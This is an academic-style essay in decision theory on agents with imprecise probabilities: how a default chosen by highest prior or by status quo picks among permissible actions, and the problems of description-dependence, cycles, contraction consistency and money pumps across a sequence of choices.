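The weights a prior gives to actions depend on what counts as one action. Suppose an agent can stay at home, leave by car or leave by train, with priors of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and all three actions are permissible. The highest-prior rule selects staying. But an agent with the same beliefs, values and habits might count the two ways of leaving as one action, with a combined prior of 0.6. The rule then selects leaving, and the agent can use the same priors to choose the car.

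Dividing actions also changes the result. If the agent distinguishes staying in to read from staying in to watch a film, with a prior of 0.2 each, Car has the highest prior, at 0.35. If it also distinguishes two routes by car, with 0.175 each, Train has the highest, at 0.25. Any of the three original actions can have the highest prior if the agent divides the others finely enough.

When there is a continuous range of actions, a change of units alone can change which action is the default. Suppose an agent will drive 60 km at a speed between 30 and 60 km an hour, with a prior spread evenly over those speeds. No speed has a higher density than any other, so the rule doesn't select one. But if the agent describes the same drives by how long they take, from one hour to two, the prior is four times as dense at one hour as at two, and the rule selects the fastest drive.

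Expected utility doesn't change in this way. The expected utility of leaving is that of whichever option the agent would take, the car or the train, rather than the sum of the two. Sampling from the prior is also unaffected as long as all the actions in a group are permissible, since the agent stays with probability 0.4 and leaves with probability 0.6 under either description. The problem arises only because the highest-prior rule selects the action with the largest probability, and probabilities add when actions merge. The status-quo rule largely avoids the problem, because dividing up the alternatives doesn't change which action keeps what the agent has.

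A defender of the highest-prior rule could reply that one description of the options is privileged, perhaps the finest one available. But the finest description favours whatever the agent does in the most uniform way. Suppose the agent has forty ways of spending an evening at home, each with a prior of 0.01, and five trains it could take, each with a prior of 0.05. It also has two routes by car, with priors of 0.25 for the usual one and 0.1 for the other. The rule selects the usual route by car because the agent's evenings at home vary more than its drives, even though the agent is more likely to stay in (0.4) than to drive (0.35).

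Another candidate is to count two actions as one whenever they have the same utility in every state. This sensibly ignores differences such as which shoe the agent puts on first. But suppose Stay has a prior of 0.4, the car 0.35 and the train 0.25. If the car and the train are equally good in every state, they count as one action with a prior of 0.6, and the agent leaves. If the train fare then rises by a penny, the car dominates the train, which drops out. Stay now has the highest prior, so the agent stays home, even though it could still take the car on exactly the same terms as before.

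The agent could instead use whatever descriptions it deliberates with. That takes the least effort, but two agents with the same habits may then act differently because they describe their options differently, and anyone who writes the agent's list of options can influence its choice. An observer also needs to know how the agent divides up its options to predict what it will do, so the rule loses some of the predictability that made it attractive.

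Comparing only complete policies doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that will only ever make this one decision has three policies (staying, driving and taking the train), and it still has to settle whether the last two count as one. When an agent makes many decisions, each policy has a tiny prior, and few agents have habits that would distinguish one policy from another.

### Whether being the default is a reason

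If being the default is a reason to take an action, a change in wording should not create or remove that reason. If the default is only a convenient way to pick among permitted actions, its dependence on wording is a nuisance but not an error.

If being the default is a reason to choose an action, the agent should take it into account when she evaluates the actions, before she works out which are permissible. For instance, the manager may value loyalty to her supplier, and that value belongs in her utilities. But a reason of ordinary strength often won't settle the choice, because a preferential gap remains when one option is made slightly better. In the example of Keep, Bet and Bet+, Keep would dominate Bet+ only if the agent added more than 5 to Keep for being the default.

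A high prior may also be evidence. If most offices of this size change supplier, they may have learned something about the coffee or the price. The manager should then revise her credal set, and the revision may rule out some actions. If she then used the same fact to choose among the remaining actions, she would be counting it twice.

A defender could say that the default is a lower-ranked reason, which counts only when all the others leave the choice unsettled. Levi's secondary criteria work this way. But such a reason is odd, because it cannot outweigh even a tiny advantage that holds under every function in the credal set, yet it settles the choice between Keep and Bet+, where as much as 5 units may be at stake.

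If being the default is not a reason at all, choosing by it is arbitrary. That is awkward for defenders of imprecise beliefs, because DiGiovanni objects to forced best guesses on the ground that it is unacceptably arbitrary to prefer one action because of a number that the evidence doesn't single out. A critic can fairly ask why an arbitrary default is better than an arbitrary probability. The best answer is probably that an agent that settles on 0.5 as the probability of H makes a claim about H, and prefers Bet+ to Keep because of it, while an agent that takes Keep by default makes no claim about which is better.

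Kaarel doubted that this kind of difference has much content. If people would pay something to switch from one permissible action to another, Kaarel found it unnatural to say that they have two kinds of preference. Similarly, an agent that regularly pays a small fee to stay with its default acts as if it prefers that action, whatever it says about permissibility. The distinction is clearer for an agent that follows the default when doing so is free but would not pay to keep it.

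An arbitrary rule can still be worth having once an agent has settled on it. It matters far more that everyone in a country drives on the same side of the road than which side they use. This is a good defence of following some fixed rule, though it would support choosing by alphabetical order equally well. A default has the further advantage that other people can often guess it without being told. But the manager's colleagues could guess any of five actions, so she would need to tell them which kind of default she follows.

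This defence is also most convincing when the rule decides little else. A rule about which side of the road to drive on still lets drivers choose where to go. If an agent's evaluation excludes hardly any actions, a rule for picking among the permissible ones decides much more about the agent's behaviour than a traffic convention decides about a driver's.

### The objection that almost everything becomes permissible

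The number of actions that evaluation excludes depends on how wide the credal set is. Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 10 and a bet that pays 11 if H happens and loses 9 otherwise. If the probability of H lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the bet's expected value is at most 5, so the certain 10 dominates it. If the evidence leaves open every probability from 0 to 1, the bet's expected value could be as high as 11, so maximality permits it. If the bet also has the higher prior, the highest-prior rule selects it, and the agent gives up a certain 10 for a gamble that leaves it either 1 better off or 19 worse off.

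Kaarel thought that maximality runs into this problem whenever it is useful. A credal set is meant to let the agent act while knowing much less about the probabilities, but Kaarel thought that a set wide enough to do that makes basically everything permissible. Kaarel compared this to choosing by the worst case, where every option looks catastrophic once the agent takes enough possibilities seriously. Kaarel didn't fully argue for this, and it is not literally true that everything becomes permissible, since Bet+ dominates Bet however wide the range is. But outside invented examples, one action is rarely better than another whatever happens.

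The most detailed case of this kind is in *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), where the philosopher Andreas Mogensen compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to children with critical illnesses, at an average cost of about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500. Mogensen argues that maximality permits someone who wants only to do the most good, impartially considered, to give to either charity, even though she seems bound to prefer the bed nets.

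Mogensen begins with indirect effects. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or reduce it, because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. Studies disagree about which effect is larger. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good, since it puts more strain on the environment but may produce more inventions. All this could slightly change the chance of human extinction, and because the future could contain so many people, even a minute change could matter more than all the lives the nets save directly. Mogensen concludes that on any reasonable probability function, the difference in expected value between the two donations comes almost entirely from the long term, where the evidence is weakest. So the credal set plausibly includes a function that favours Make-A-Wish, and one such function is enough for maximality to permit donating there.

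The argument depends mostly on the step from weak evidence to a function that favours Make-A-Wish, and Mogensen admits that this step rests largely on intuition. No accepted theory specifies how wide a credal set should be on given evidence. He conjectures that the result extends to GiveWell's other leading charities, and he doubts that projects aimed directly at the long-term future would avoid it, because there is little evidence about whether they work.

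E-admissibility might exclude more options than maximality does. On a function where bed nets do harm by increasing the population, a family planning programme would presumably do more good than granting a wish. If some alternative is better than the wish on each function, E-admissibility forbids the wish, but maximality still permits it unless the same alternative is better on all of them. Mogensen leaves open whether suitable alternatives exist. He doesn't insist on maximality either, and is inclined to think that the usual rankings of charities are true. In a later online discussion he blamed the rule, which he thought gives too much influence to functions that put a lot of weight on possible bad effects.

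A critic of maximality gave a simpler example in a 2026 essay competition on cluelessness, the condition of being unable to compare the long-run effects of one's actions. An agent thinks a pause in AI development has a probability between 0.45 and 0.65 of reducing existential risk. The agent can support a pause, oppose one or do nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that supporting a pause is worth 1 if it would reduce the risk and −1 if it would not, that these values are reversed for opposing it, and that doing nothing is worth 0. The expected value is then between −0.1 and 0.3 for supporting a pause and between −0.3 and 0.1 for opposing one. None of the three actions dominates another, so maximality permits them all.

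In a case like this one, maximality depends only on the ends of the range, as the critic complained, because the expected values change in a straight line between them. Most of the range lies above 0.5, but that makes no difference to what is permissible. If supporting a pause became better by 0.05, an agent with exactly even odds would support it, whereas with the range from 0.45 to 0.65 all three actions would still be permissible. The critic therefore went too far in claiming that the result is the same for both agents.

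DiGiovanni accepts that it is strange and disturbing if almost everything is permissible, but he doesn't think this counts against imprecise beliefs. He thinks it is a mistake to shape one's beliefs to give the guidance one hoped for. He also argues that calling the result a disaster assumes that someone who cares impartially about the whole future must have some idea what to do, which is the point in dispute. He blames those impartial values for the result. In 2026 he added that imprecision comes in degrees and seems much more severe for the impartial good than for local matters. On that view, maximality can still rule out many options when someone is choosing a flat or a pension.

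This reply seems sound as a defence of wide credal sets, since beliefs should follow the evidence even when the result is inconvenient, but it doesn't support using a default. If every action on the menu is permissible, the highest-prior rule selects the one with the highest prior, which the agent could have identified without evaluating anything. Two people who hope for opposite outcomes will then do the same thing if they have the same prior. A donor who already gives to Make-A-Wish and follows the status-quo rule will keep giving there even if the cost of saving a life from malaria halves, provided that some function still favours Make-A-Wish. In such cases the agent's choice depends almost entirely on the default, and therefore mostly on what "default" means and how the default is described.

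### Other ways to choose when evaluation excludes little

If the default decides so much, it matters whether a different way of choosing would do better. *The Learning Trap* is a 2026 essay by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which a software engineer posted after reproducing its results. It compares two agents with the same imprecise beliefs. One takes the safe option unless an alternative is clearly better, and the other picks at random among undominated options. A third agent, with precise beliefs, serves as a benchmark.

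The agents face ten projects of unknown value, about half of them harmful, and a safe option worth 0. They choose 500 times and get noisy feedback on whatever project they try. Over 300 runs, the precise agent earned about 661 on average and the random picker about 670, a difference the essay treats as noise. The agent that defaulted to the safe option earned exactly 0, because it never tried a project and so never learned which were good. The random picker's undominated options fell from eleven to one.

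This is good evidence against one kind of default in one kind of setting. The essay stipulated that the safe option was the default. An agent whose highest prior fell on one of the projects would try that project, drop it if the results showed it to be harmful, and move to the next. It would usually stop at the first project that proved better than nothing, even if untried ones might be better. On the essay's assumptions, such a project is worth about 0.8 a step on average, compared with about 1.5 for the best of the ten.

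The result also requires feedback. When the essay's agents made a single decision with symmetrical evidence and never saw the consequences, acting on an arbitrary best guess did no better than tossing a coin or abstaining. The effects that worry Mogensen are closer to this case, since nobody will observe them for centuries. DiGiovanni replied to the essay that he had never recommended inaction as a default. He claims that impartial altruism gives no reason to favour any option, including inaction, over any other, and that people can have other kinds of reasons for their choices.

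Another essay, which won a prize in the same competition, uses a default belief instead of a default action. In its example, the probability of a proposition X might be below 0.01 or above 0.99. One action saves 100 lives if X is true, another saves 100 if X is false, and a third saves one life for certain. If these are the only actions available, maximality permits all three, so someone whose default is to save the one life could do that. The author thinks this is wrong and, like Troffaes, points to a mixture that does better. Tossing a coin to choose between the other two actions would save 50 lives in expectation, whatever the probability of X.

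The author therefore excludes any action that is not E-admissible. If several actions remain after other moral considerations are taken into account, the agent may take any of them. The author would personally try to take the one that is best by the probabilities one would give if forced to name a number. In the example of Keep, Bet and Bet+, an agent whose forced answer for H is 0.4 takes Keep, which is worth 10 against 9 for Bet+. If both payoffs of Bet+ rise by 2.9, the agent switches to Bet+. Unlike the highest-prior rule, this method takes the stakes into account and isn't affected by merging or dividing actions. But the agent has to act on a number that it doesn't think its evidence supports. Jesse Clifton, one of the competition's judges, also thought that being best under one probability function is very weak support for an action, because the same action may look terrible under another.

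Magnus Vinding, another prizewinner, compares the midpoints of the actions' ranges of expected values. In the example of the pause, supporting has a midpoint of 0.1, doing nothing has 0 and opposing has −0.1, so the agent has some reason to support a pause. This method uses information that maximality discards, but Clifton pointed out that the order of the midpoints can reverse when the same background consequences are added to both actions. DiGiovanni doubted that the ends of the range are clear enough to define a usable midpoint when the question concerns the whole future.

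Several contributors prefer to use other values before resorting to a default. Under a proposal called lexical filtering, the agent ranks its moral views and uses each in turn to narrow down the actions that the previous ones left open. A donor who finds the two charities incomparable in their total effects might choose the bed nets because she cares about the children alive today. This gives her a reason for her choice, which a default may not. She would need a default only if several actions remained after she had applied every view on her list.

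A related method, metanormative bracketing, sets aside the views on which the options are incomparable and follows the combined verdict of the rest. It has a problem much like that of the car and the train. One person groups all her long-term views together. As a group they give no answer, so she follows her near-term view, which favours intervening. Someone else with the same views separates out the long-term view that prioritises reducing suffering, which opposes intervening. The remaining views give no answer as a group, so he does not intervene.

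## Whether the choices are consistent from menu to menu

If an agent has fixed a prior and a way of describing its actions, and no two actions have the same prior, the highest-prior rule picks one action from every finite menu. Its choices may still be inconsistent from menu to menu. Choice theorists test for consistency by comparing what an agent chooses from menus that share some actions, and the rule can fail this test with only three actions.

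### A cycle across three menus

The priors are again 0.5 for Bet, 0.3 for Keep and 0.2 for Bet+. Two actions are comparable if one dominates the other. Bet+ dominates Bet, and Keep is not comparable with either.

| Menu | Permissible | Choice | What settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, Bet | Both | Bet | Prior |
| Bet, Bet+ | Bet+ | Bet+ | Dominance |
| Keep, Bet+ | Both | Keep | Prior |
| Keep, Bet, Bet+ | Keep, Bet+ | Keep | Prior, once dominance has excluded Bet |

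When only two actions are available, the agent chooses Bet over Keep, Keep over Bet+, and Bet+ over Bet. These choices form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them, because Bet would have to score higher than itself.

The cycle arises because the prior and dominance rank Bet and Bet+ in opposite orders. Neither could produce a cycle alone, because the prior puts the actions in a single order and dominance is transitive: if a dominates b and b dominates c, then a dominates c.

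Such disagreements are likely if the prior records the agent's habits. An improved version of a familiar action often starts with a low prior because the agent has seldom or never taken it. The new action that paid a safe 12 and had a prior of zero is another example. The agent would take it over Keep, Keep over Bet+, and Bet+ over the new action.

### Contraction consistency

With all three actions available, the agent takes Keep. If someone withdraws Bet+, which the agent was not going to take, it switches to Bet. This breaks contraction consistency, which Sen called property alpha. If an agent takes an action from a menu, it must also take that action from any smaller menu that still includes it:

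If c(M) = a, and N is a part of M that contains a, then c(N) = a.

Bradley illustrates the requirement with a diner who chooses chicken over fish and steak, then switches to steak when the waiter says there is no more fish. The switch might be justified if the diner learned something about the kitchen from the lack of fish. The agent has no such justification, because it learns nothing about H from the withdrawal of Bet+ and the other payoffs stay the same.

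Maximality itself satisfies contraction consistency. If nothing on a large menu dominates an action, nothing on a smaller menu drawn from it does either, so the action remains permissible. Using the prior to choose among the permissible actions can violate contraction consistency. Bet has the highest prior of the three actions but is impermissible while Bet+ is available. If Bet+ is removed, Bet becomes permissible and the agent chooses it.

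Bradley also discusses path independence, a slightly stronger requirement. An agent that splits a menu into parts, chooses from each part and then chooses among the winners should end up with what it would have taken from the whole menu. Here the result depends on the split:

- If the agent compares Keep with Bet first, Bet wins and then loses to Bet+.
- If it compares Bet with Bet+ first, Bet+ wins and then loses to Keep.
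- If it compares Keep with Bet+ first, Keep wins and then loses to Bet.

So someone who controls the order of the comparisons can get the agent to take any of the three, including Bet, which it would never take from the full menu.

Other ways of completing a permissive rule have the same fault. Bradley gives a case, which he credits to Teddy Seidenfeld, against Levi's use of security to choose among E-admissible actions. The probability that a coin lands heads could be anything from 0 to 1. One option pays £10 on heads and nothing on tails, and another pays £3 either way. Both are E-admissible, so an agent using security chooses the £3, which has the better worst case. Now add a third option that loses £1 on heads and pays £8 on tails. At every probability of heads, one of the two bets has an expected value above £4, so the £3 is no longer E-admissible. The agent then chooses the £10 bet,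 because at worst it pays nothing, while the new option could lose £1. Adding an option that the agent does not take has changed its choice from the safe payment to a gamble.

Choosing the action with the smallest regret is also inconsistent from menu to menu. In Bradley's case, two bets each win £10 or lose £5 on opposite sides of a coin. An agent using regret accepts either bet when it is the only one on offer, but declines both when they are offered together.

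### When the prior produces a cycle

When menus are finite and no two actions have the same prior, whether the highest-prior rule is consistent depends on how the prior relates to dominance.

Suppose the prior respects dominance, so that an action always has a higher prior than anything it dominates. Then the highest-prior action on any menu is permissible, because any action that dominated it would have a higher prior. The rule therefore selects that action, and the agent would make the same choices if it took the highest-prior action on every menu without checking what was permissible. Because its choices follow one complete ranking, they cannot form a cycle or break contraction consistency.

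Now suppose the prior does not respect dominance. Some action y dominates x, but x has the higher prior. Suppose also that a third action z is comparable with neither, and that its prior lies between theirs. Then:

- From x and z, the agent takes x, because neither dominates the other and x has the higher prior.
- From z and y, it takes z for the same reason.
- From x and y, it takes y, because y dominates x.
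- From all three, it takes z, because y excludes x and z has a higher prior than y.

In the example, x is Bet, y is Bet+ and z is Keep.

The rule can produce a cycle of three actions only in this way. Priors are numbers, so choices made by prior alone cannot form a cycle. If dominance decided two of the three choices, transitivity would decide the third in the direction that prevents a cycle. So dominance must decide one choice and the prior the other two, as with x, y and z. Any longer cycle of choices between pairs contains a cycle of three, so if no three actions are arranged this way, there are no cycles, and the agent's choices from larger menus also follow a single ranking.

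A prior can therefore conflict with dominance without making the agent's choices inconsistent. Suppose Bet has a prior of 0.5, Bet+ has 0.3 and Keep has 0.2. Bet has a higher prior than Bet+, which dominates it, but the agent's choices still fit a single ranking, with Bet+ first, Bet second and Keep last. Of the six possible orders of the three priors, only Bet, Keep, Bet+ (from highest to lowest) produces a cycle. An agent with many actions has many more chances of a cycle. A small improvement such as Bet+ dominates the original however wide the credal set is, but a wider set makes more of the other actions incomparable with both, and any of those could have a prior between the two.

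An agent could avoid the problem by adjusting its prior to respect dominance. In the example, it could move Bet+ to the top and take Bet+ from the full menu, or move Bet to the bottom and take Keep. Dominance gives no reason to prefer either change. The agent also has to work out which actions dominate which before it can make either one. But the prior was supposed to be a weight that each action had before evaluation, and such a prior will respect dominance only by luck.

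Some rankings respect dominance automatically. If action a has higher expected utility than action b under every function in a credal set that includes its endpoints, then a's worst expected utility is also higher than b's. Ranking actions by their worst case is therefore consistent when the agent applies it to the maximal options, as Walley allows. This ranking puts Keep first, then Bet+, then Bet, and withdrawing an action the agent would not have taken never changes its choice. Levi's method is not consistent because E-admissibility can exclude an action that no single alternative dominates, as it excluded the safe £3.

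### Rational shortlist methods

Economists have studied procedures with this structure for reasons unrelated to imprecise probabilities. In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti (2007) define a rational shortlist method as a procedure that applies two criteria in a fixed order. Each criterion is an asymmetric relation, which means that if x beats y, then y does not beat x. The agent first discards every action that another action on the menu beats on criterion P1. From the shortlist that remains, it discards every action that another one beats on P2, and exactly one action must survive:

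{c(M)} = max(max(M; P1); P2),

where max(M; P) is the set of actions in M that nothing in M beats according to P. The highest-prior rule, applied to the actions that maximality permits, is a rational shortlist method. P1 is dominance, and P2 is having a higher prior.

Manzini and Mariotti give an example with the same pattern as Keep, Bet and Bet+. An arbitrator has to pick one of three allocations, a (corresponding to Bet), b (Keep) and c (Bet+). Allocation c is a Pareto improvement on a, which means it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. No other pair can be ranked this way. The arbitrator thinks a is fairer than b and b is fairer than c, but considers fairness only between allocations that can't be ranked by the Pareto criterion. So the arbitrator picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, and picks b when all three are available. Manzini and Mariotti call this an "entirely reasonable"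 way for an arbitrator to decide.

They prove that a choice function, which selects one action from every menu, is a rational shortlist method if and only if it has two properties:

- Expansion: if the agent takes an action from each of two menus, it also takes it from the menu that combines them.
- Weak WARP: if the agent takes x when only x and y are available, and also takes x from a larger menu that includes y, then it does not take y from any menu in between, that is, one with x, y and some of the larger menu's other actions.

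The second property is named after the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), the usual standard of consistency. Under WARP, an agent that takes x when y is available never takes y when x is available. The agent in the example violates WARP by taking Keep from the full menu but Bet from the menu of Keep and Bet. Weak WARP allows such reversals but limits where they can happen.

The example satisfies Expansion. Keep is the only action the agent takes from more than one of the four menus. It takes Keep from the menu of Keep and Bet+ and from the full menu, and combining those two gives the full menu again. In general, an agent that takes x from two menus also takes x from the combined menu. Nothing on either menu dominates x, and any rival permissible on the combined menu was also permissible on the smaller menu it came from, where x had the higher prior.

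With only three actions, no menu lies strictly between a pair and the full menu, so Weak WARP is satisfied trivially. Testing it requires a fourth action, such as a bet that pays 23 if H happens and nothing otherwise, with the lowest prior of the four. This bet dominates Bet but is comparable with neither Keep nor Bet+. The agent takes Keep from the full menu and from the pair of Keep and Bet+. Weak WARP therefore forbids taking Bet+ from either three-action menu that contains Keep and Bet+. The agent takes Keep from each of these menus, because nothing on them dominates Keep and Keep has the highest prior of the permissible actions.

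Expansion rules out one pattern that might seem natural for a default. Manzini and Mariotti describe a commuter who takes one route whenever only one other is open, but takes a different route when all three are open. They call this "default route" and show that no rational shortlist method can produce it. An action that no alternative beats one-on-one also remains unbeaten when all the alternatives are present.

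A default can behave this way if the agent uses E-admissibility instead of maximality. E-admissibility permits declining when only one of Bradley's two bets is on offer, but not when both are. If declining has the highest prior, the agent therefore turns down each bet on its own but has to bet when offered both. This makes the highest-prior rule less consistent across menus under E-admissibility than under maximality.

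Manzini and Mariotti point out that their proof of Expansion does not extend to procedures with more than two criteria. DiGiovanni's method may use more than two, because he looks for further principles after excluding dominated actions. If those principles leave some pairs of actions unranked, his choices may violate Expansion even if he always ends by taking the default.

### Consistency with a fixed status quo

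The status-quo rule behaves differently, because it compares each alternative with one fixed option. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, developed a theory of such choices that includes ordinary utility maximisation as the case where the agent has no status quo. Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, later gave simpler axioms, which are equivalent to the original ones when the number of alternatives is finite. The agent's choice now depends on both the menu and the status quo, if there is one, and ties are allowed. The axioms are:

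- WARP holds among menus with the same status quo.
- An agent that is willing to leave x for y would take y alone over x if it had no status quo. And if it is willing to take y from a menu when x is the status quo, it takes y alone from that menu when y is the status quo.
- A status quo has no effect if the agent would not insist on keeping it against any of the alternatives on the menu, and would strictly prefer at least one of them if it had no status quo.

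Under the last axiom, someone who will be homeless unless she accepts a job in Boston or San Diego should choose between the jobs as if she had no status quo. Masatlioglu and Ok admit that the axiom is less convincing when the status quo is a job in New York that she is sure to leave, since that job might still affect how she views the jobs in Boston and San Diego.

They prove that an agent satisfies the axioms if and only if its choices can be described as follows. There are criteria u₁ to uₖ, each of which scores every alternative. Without a status quo, the agent takes the alternative with the highest total score. With a status quo x, it considers only the alternatives that score at least as high as x on every criterion, and takes the one with the highest total. Since x itself always qualifies, the agent keeps x if nothing else does.

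The example fits this model if the two criteria are expected utility at the two ends of the credal set, where H has probability 0.3 and 0.7. The totals are then 20 for Keep, 20 for Bet and 22 for Bet+.

| Menu | Holding Keep | Holding Bet | Holding Bet+ | No status quo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, Bet | Keep | Bet | – | Either |
| Bet, Bet+ | – | Bet+ | Bet+ | Bet+ |
| Keep, Bet+ | Keep | – | Bet+ | Bet+ |
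| Keep, Bet, Bet+ | Keep | Bet+ | Bet+ | Bet+ |

The choices in each column are consistent. An agent that holds Keep checks whether each alternative is at least as good as Keep on both criteria, and the result doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. Under the highest-prior rule, an action is permitted only if comparison with every other action on the menu doesn't rule it out, so removing one action can make another permitted again.

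Choices can still differ between columns, but the theorem limits how they can change with the status quo. Every move raises the total score, so an agent that keeps moving can never return to where it started. The agent also can't move from z to x and then from x to y if y was available the first time. Those moves would require y to be at least as good as x on every criterion, and x at least as good as z, so y would have qualified at the start with a higher total than x. Masatlioglu and Ok's more general 2013 model allows such a pair of moves, because in it the status quo can also change how attractive the alternatives look relative to each other.

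*Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion* (Ortoleva 2008) extends the theory to credal sets. Ortoleva's agent leaves the status quo only for an act that does at least as well under every probability function in the set and better under some. This matches Bewley's rule, but Ortoleva argues in the opposite direction, deriving the set of probability functions from an assumed bias towards the status quo. A further axiom makes the agent an ordinary expected-utility maximiser when it has no status quo. The agent then also has one particular function from inside the credal set, which it uses to choose among the acts that improve on the status quo.

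Ortoleva's rule settles a case that Bewley's rule left open, in which an agent that holds Bet can exchange it for Bet+ or for a bet that pays 23 if H happens. If the agent's particular probability function gives H a probability of 0.5, Bet+ is worth 11 and the other bet 11.5, so the agent takes the other bet. Ortoleva's agent has a precise opinion all along and sets it aside only when deciding whether to leave the status quo. But someone who adopted a credal set because the evidence supported no single probability will not want to use one to choose between the bets.

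### Whether the inconsistency is a fault

Economists have reason to regard a cycle as irrational because, as Manzini and Mariotti explain, whichever alternative one proposes as the agent's favourite, the agent judges another to be better. Yet cycles are common. In an experiment that Manzini and Mariotti cite, 64% of the subjects had at least one cycle among three alternatives. That makes cyclical choice worth modelling, but it doesn't show that it is rational.

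The reply is that this reasoning assumes every choice expresses a preference. An agent with a credal set prefers Bet+ to Bet but has no preference between Keep and either bet, so it can take Bet from one menu and Keep from another without contradicting its beliefs or values. On De Bock's reading, where the agent has not yet chosen any of the permissible actions, contraction consistency restricts which actions are permissible, and maximality satisfies it. Keep is permissible whether or not Bet+ is on the menu, and the agent merely picks differently from the two menus.

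Arbitrary picking would usually be less consistent. Maximality leaves two actions open on three of the four menus of Keep, Bet and Bet+, so it permits eight ways of choosing from them, and only three of these follow a single ranking. An agent that tosses a fair coin whenever two actions are permissible therefore has a 5/8 probability of choosing inconsistently, though few people would call it irrational for that. Depending on the prior, the highest-prior rule produces either one of the three consistent patterns or the cycle, which is one of the five inconsistent ones.

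Requiring consistent picks amounts to requiring the agent to behave as if its preferences were complete. Suppose its picks satisfy contraction consistency on every menu. If it takes x from some menu that includes y, it must also take x when only x and y are available, so it can never take y from a menu that includes x. This is the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), and Manzini and Mariotti note that choices satisfy WARP exactly when they follow a complete ranking. A defender of incomplete preferences can reasonably ask for an independent argument for consistency. One such argument is that the agent would otherwise lose money, but whether it would depends on how it handles a series of choices.

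A sceptic can answer that the agent doesn't behave like someone without a preference. The rule ignores the sizes of the payoffs, so the agent would still take Bet over Keep every time if Keep paid 13.9 instead of 10, whereas someone who chose by tossing a coin would take Keep half the time.

The defender's best response is that an observer can tell which choices express a preference by looking at more menus. Suppose the observer knows that the agent discards dominated actions and then follows a fixed order, but knows neither the dominance relation nor the order. From the cycle, the observer can infer that exactly one of the three pairwise choices rests on dominance. If Keep dominated Bet+, the agent would discard Bet+ from the full menu and choose Bet over Keep. If Bet dominated Keep, it would discard Keep and choose Bet+ over Bet. It actually chooses Keep, so Bet+ must dominate Bet. The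 observer can then treat the other two pairwise choices as mere picks. This response seems right, though it won't persuade someone who thinks a preference is just a fixed habit of picking.

Even if the agent's preferences are in order, the rule makes the agent easy to steer. A seller who wants it to take Keep instead of Bet only has to offer Bet+ as well, knowing that the agent won't take it. An agent that tossed a coin would still have a one-half chance of taking Keep after the same offer. The seller's tactic works because the agent is predictable, which was one of the main reasons to use a default. If a way of picking needs only to be convenient and harmless, a ranking that respects dominance is less open to this influence, although it takes the agent more work to construct.

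Choices that change with the status quo are easier to defend. The philosopher Jacob Nebel argues that a bias towards the status quo is sometimes fully rational. He thinks theories that judge a person's preferences only by her own attitudes cannot plausibly condemn the bias. He also discusses a theory on which it is rational to favour valuable things that already exist. An agent that keeps whichever of Keep and Bet it already holds could appeal to either argument. Neither argument supports switching from Keep to Bet because Bet+ is no longer available, since what the agent already holds may be the same with or without Bet+ on the menu.

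## What happens over a sequence of choices

A cycle in an agent's choices does the agent no harm until someone offers it a series of exchanges. If it judges each offer separately, it may accept every one and end up with less than it started with. The status-quo rule prevents this, but the highest-prior rule sometimes doesn't. But an agent that declines offers by default can miss a guaranteed gain.

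### Three offers that lead back to the start

Suppose the agent holds Bet. It assigns the gambles priors of 0.5 for Bet, 0.3 for Keep and 0.2 for Bet+, regardless of any fees it has paid. A seller makes three offers in turn.

| Offer | Highest-prior rule | Status-quo rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bet+ for Bet and a fee of 0.5 | Accepts, gaining 0.5 whatever happens | Accepts for the same reason |
| Keep for Bet+ | Accepts, because neither dominates and Keep has the higher prior | Declines, because Keep does not dominate Bet+ |
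| Bet for Keep | Accepts, because neither dominates and Bet has the higher prior | Has no Keep to exchange |
| Final position | Bet minus 0.5 | Bet+ minus 0.5 |

The agent that follows the highest-prior rule ends with the gamble it started with and is 0.5 poorer whatever happens, so it would have done better to refuse all three offers. The seller doesn't need an opinion about H to make this profit, and can repeat the offers as long as the agent's priors stay the same.

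Refusing to pay for arbitrary changes wouldn't protect the agent, because the seller charges only for the move from Bet to Bet+, which is a real improvement. An agent that pays for arbitrary changes can lose much more. It would pay up to 3 to exchange Bet+ for Keep, because Keep minus 3 is still worth as much as Bet+ if H has a probability of 0.3. By the same reasoning, it would pay up to 4 to exchange Keep for Bet. With the fee of almost 1 for moving from Bet to Bet+, a single round could cost it nearly 8.

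The seller's scheme works only with the order of priors that produces the cycle. With any other order, the agent stops at Bet+ or Keep, and Bet doesn't dominate either one, even after the fee of 0.5.

### Mandler's defence of keeping what one has

The status-quo rule is safe against every series of this kind. Each exchange gives the agent something that, even after the fee, dominates what it had before. Because dominance is transitive, an agent that has made one or more exchanges ends with something that dominates what it had at the start.

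The economist Michael Mandler offers a similar defence of people who hold on to what they have. Behavioural economists usually explain this behaviour by supposing that a person's preferences change with her possessions. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats her as a different agent whenever her possessions change, which makes it impossible to judge whether her decisions make her better or worse off. Suppose someone refuses Keep while she holds Bet and refuses Bet while she holds Keep. If her preferences changed with her holdings, each exchange would be good by one set of preferences and bad by the other. Mandler proposes instead that her preferences stay the same but are incomplete. On that view, Bet+ is better for her than Bet whatever she holds, and there is no fact about whether Keep is better than either.

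Mandler concludes that keeping the status quo is consistent with self-interest and that there is no reason for the habit to disappear. People have a reason to give up a habit that loses them money, but this one never leaves them with less than they had.

Such a person's choices can still look irrational. She keeps Bet when offered Keep, keeps Keep when offered Bet+, and exchanges Bet for Bet+ whenever she can. These choices form the same cycle as those of the agent that lost 0.5 to the seller, but she never completes it, because the only exchange she makes is Bet for Bet+. *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler, 2005) argues that incomplete preferences can make intransitive choices rational. *The Rationality of Choice* (Mandler, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "preference". Preferences can be incomplete if they are judgements about one's own welfare, and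 intransitive if they are patterns of choice. In both cases the agent can avoid harm by keeping the status quo.

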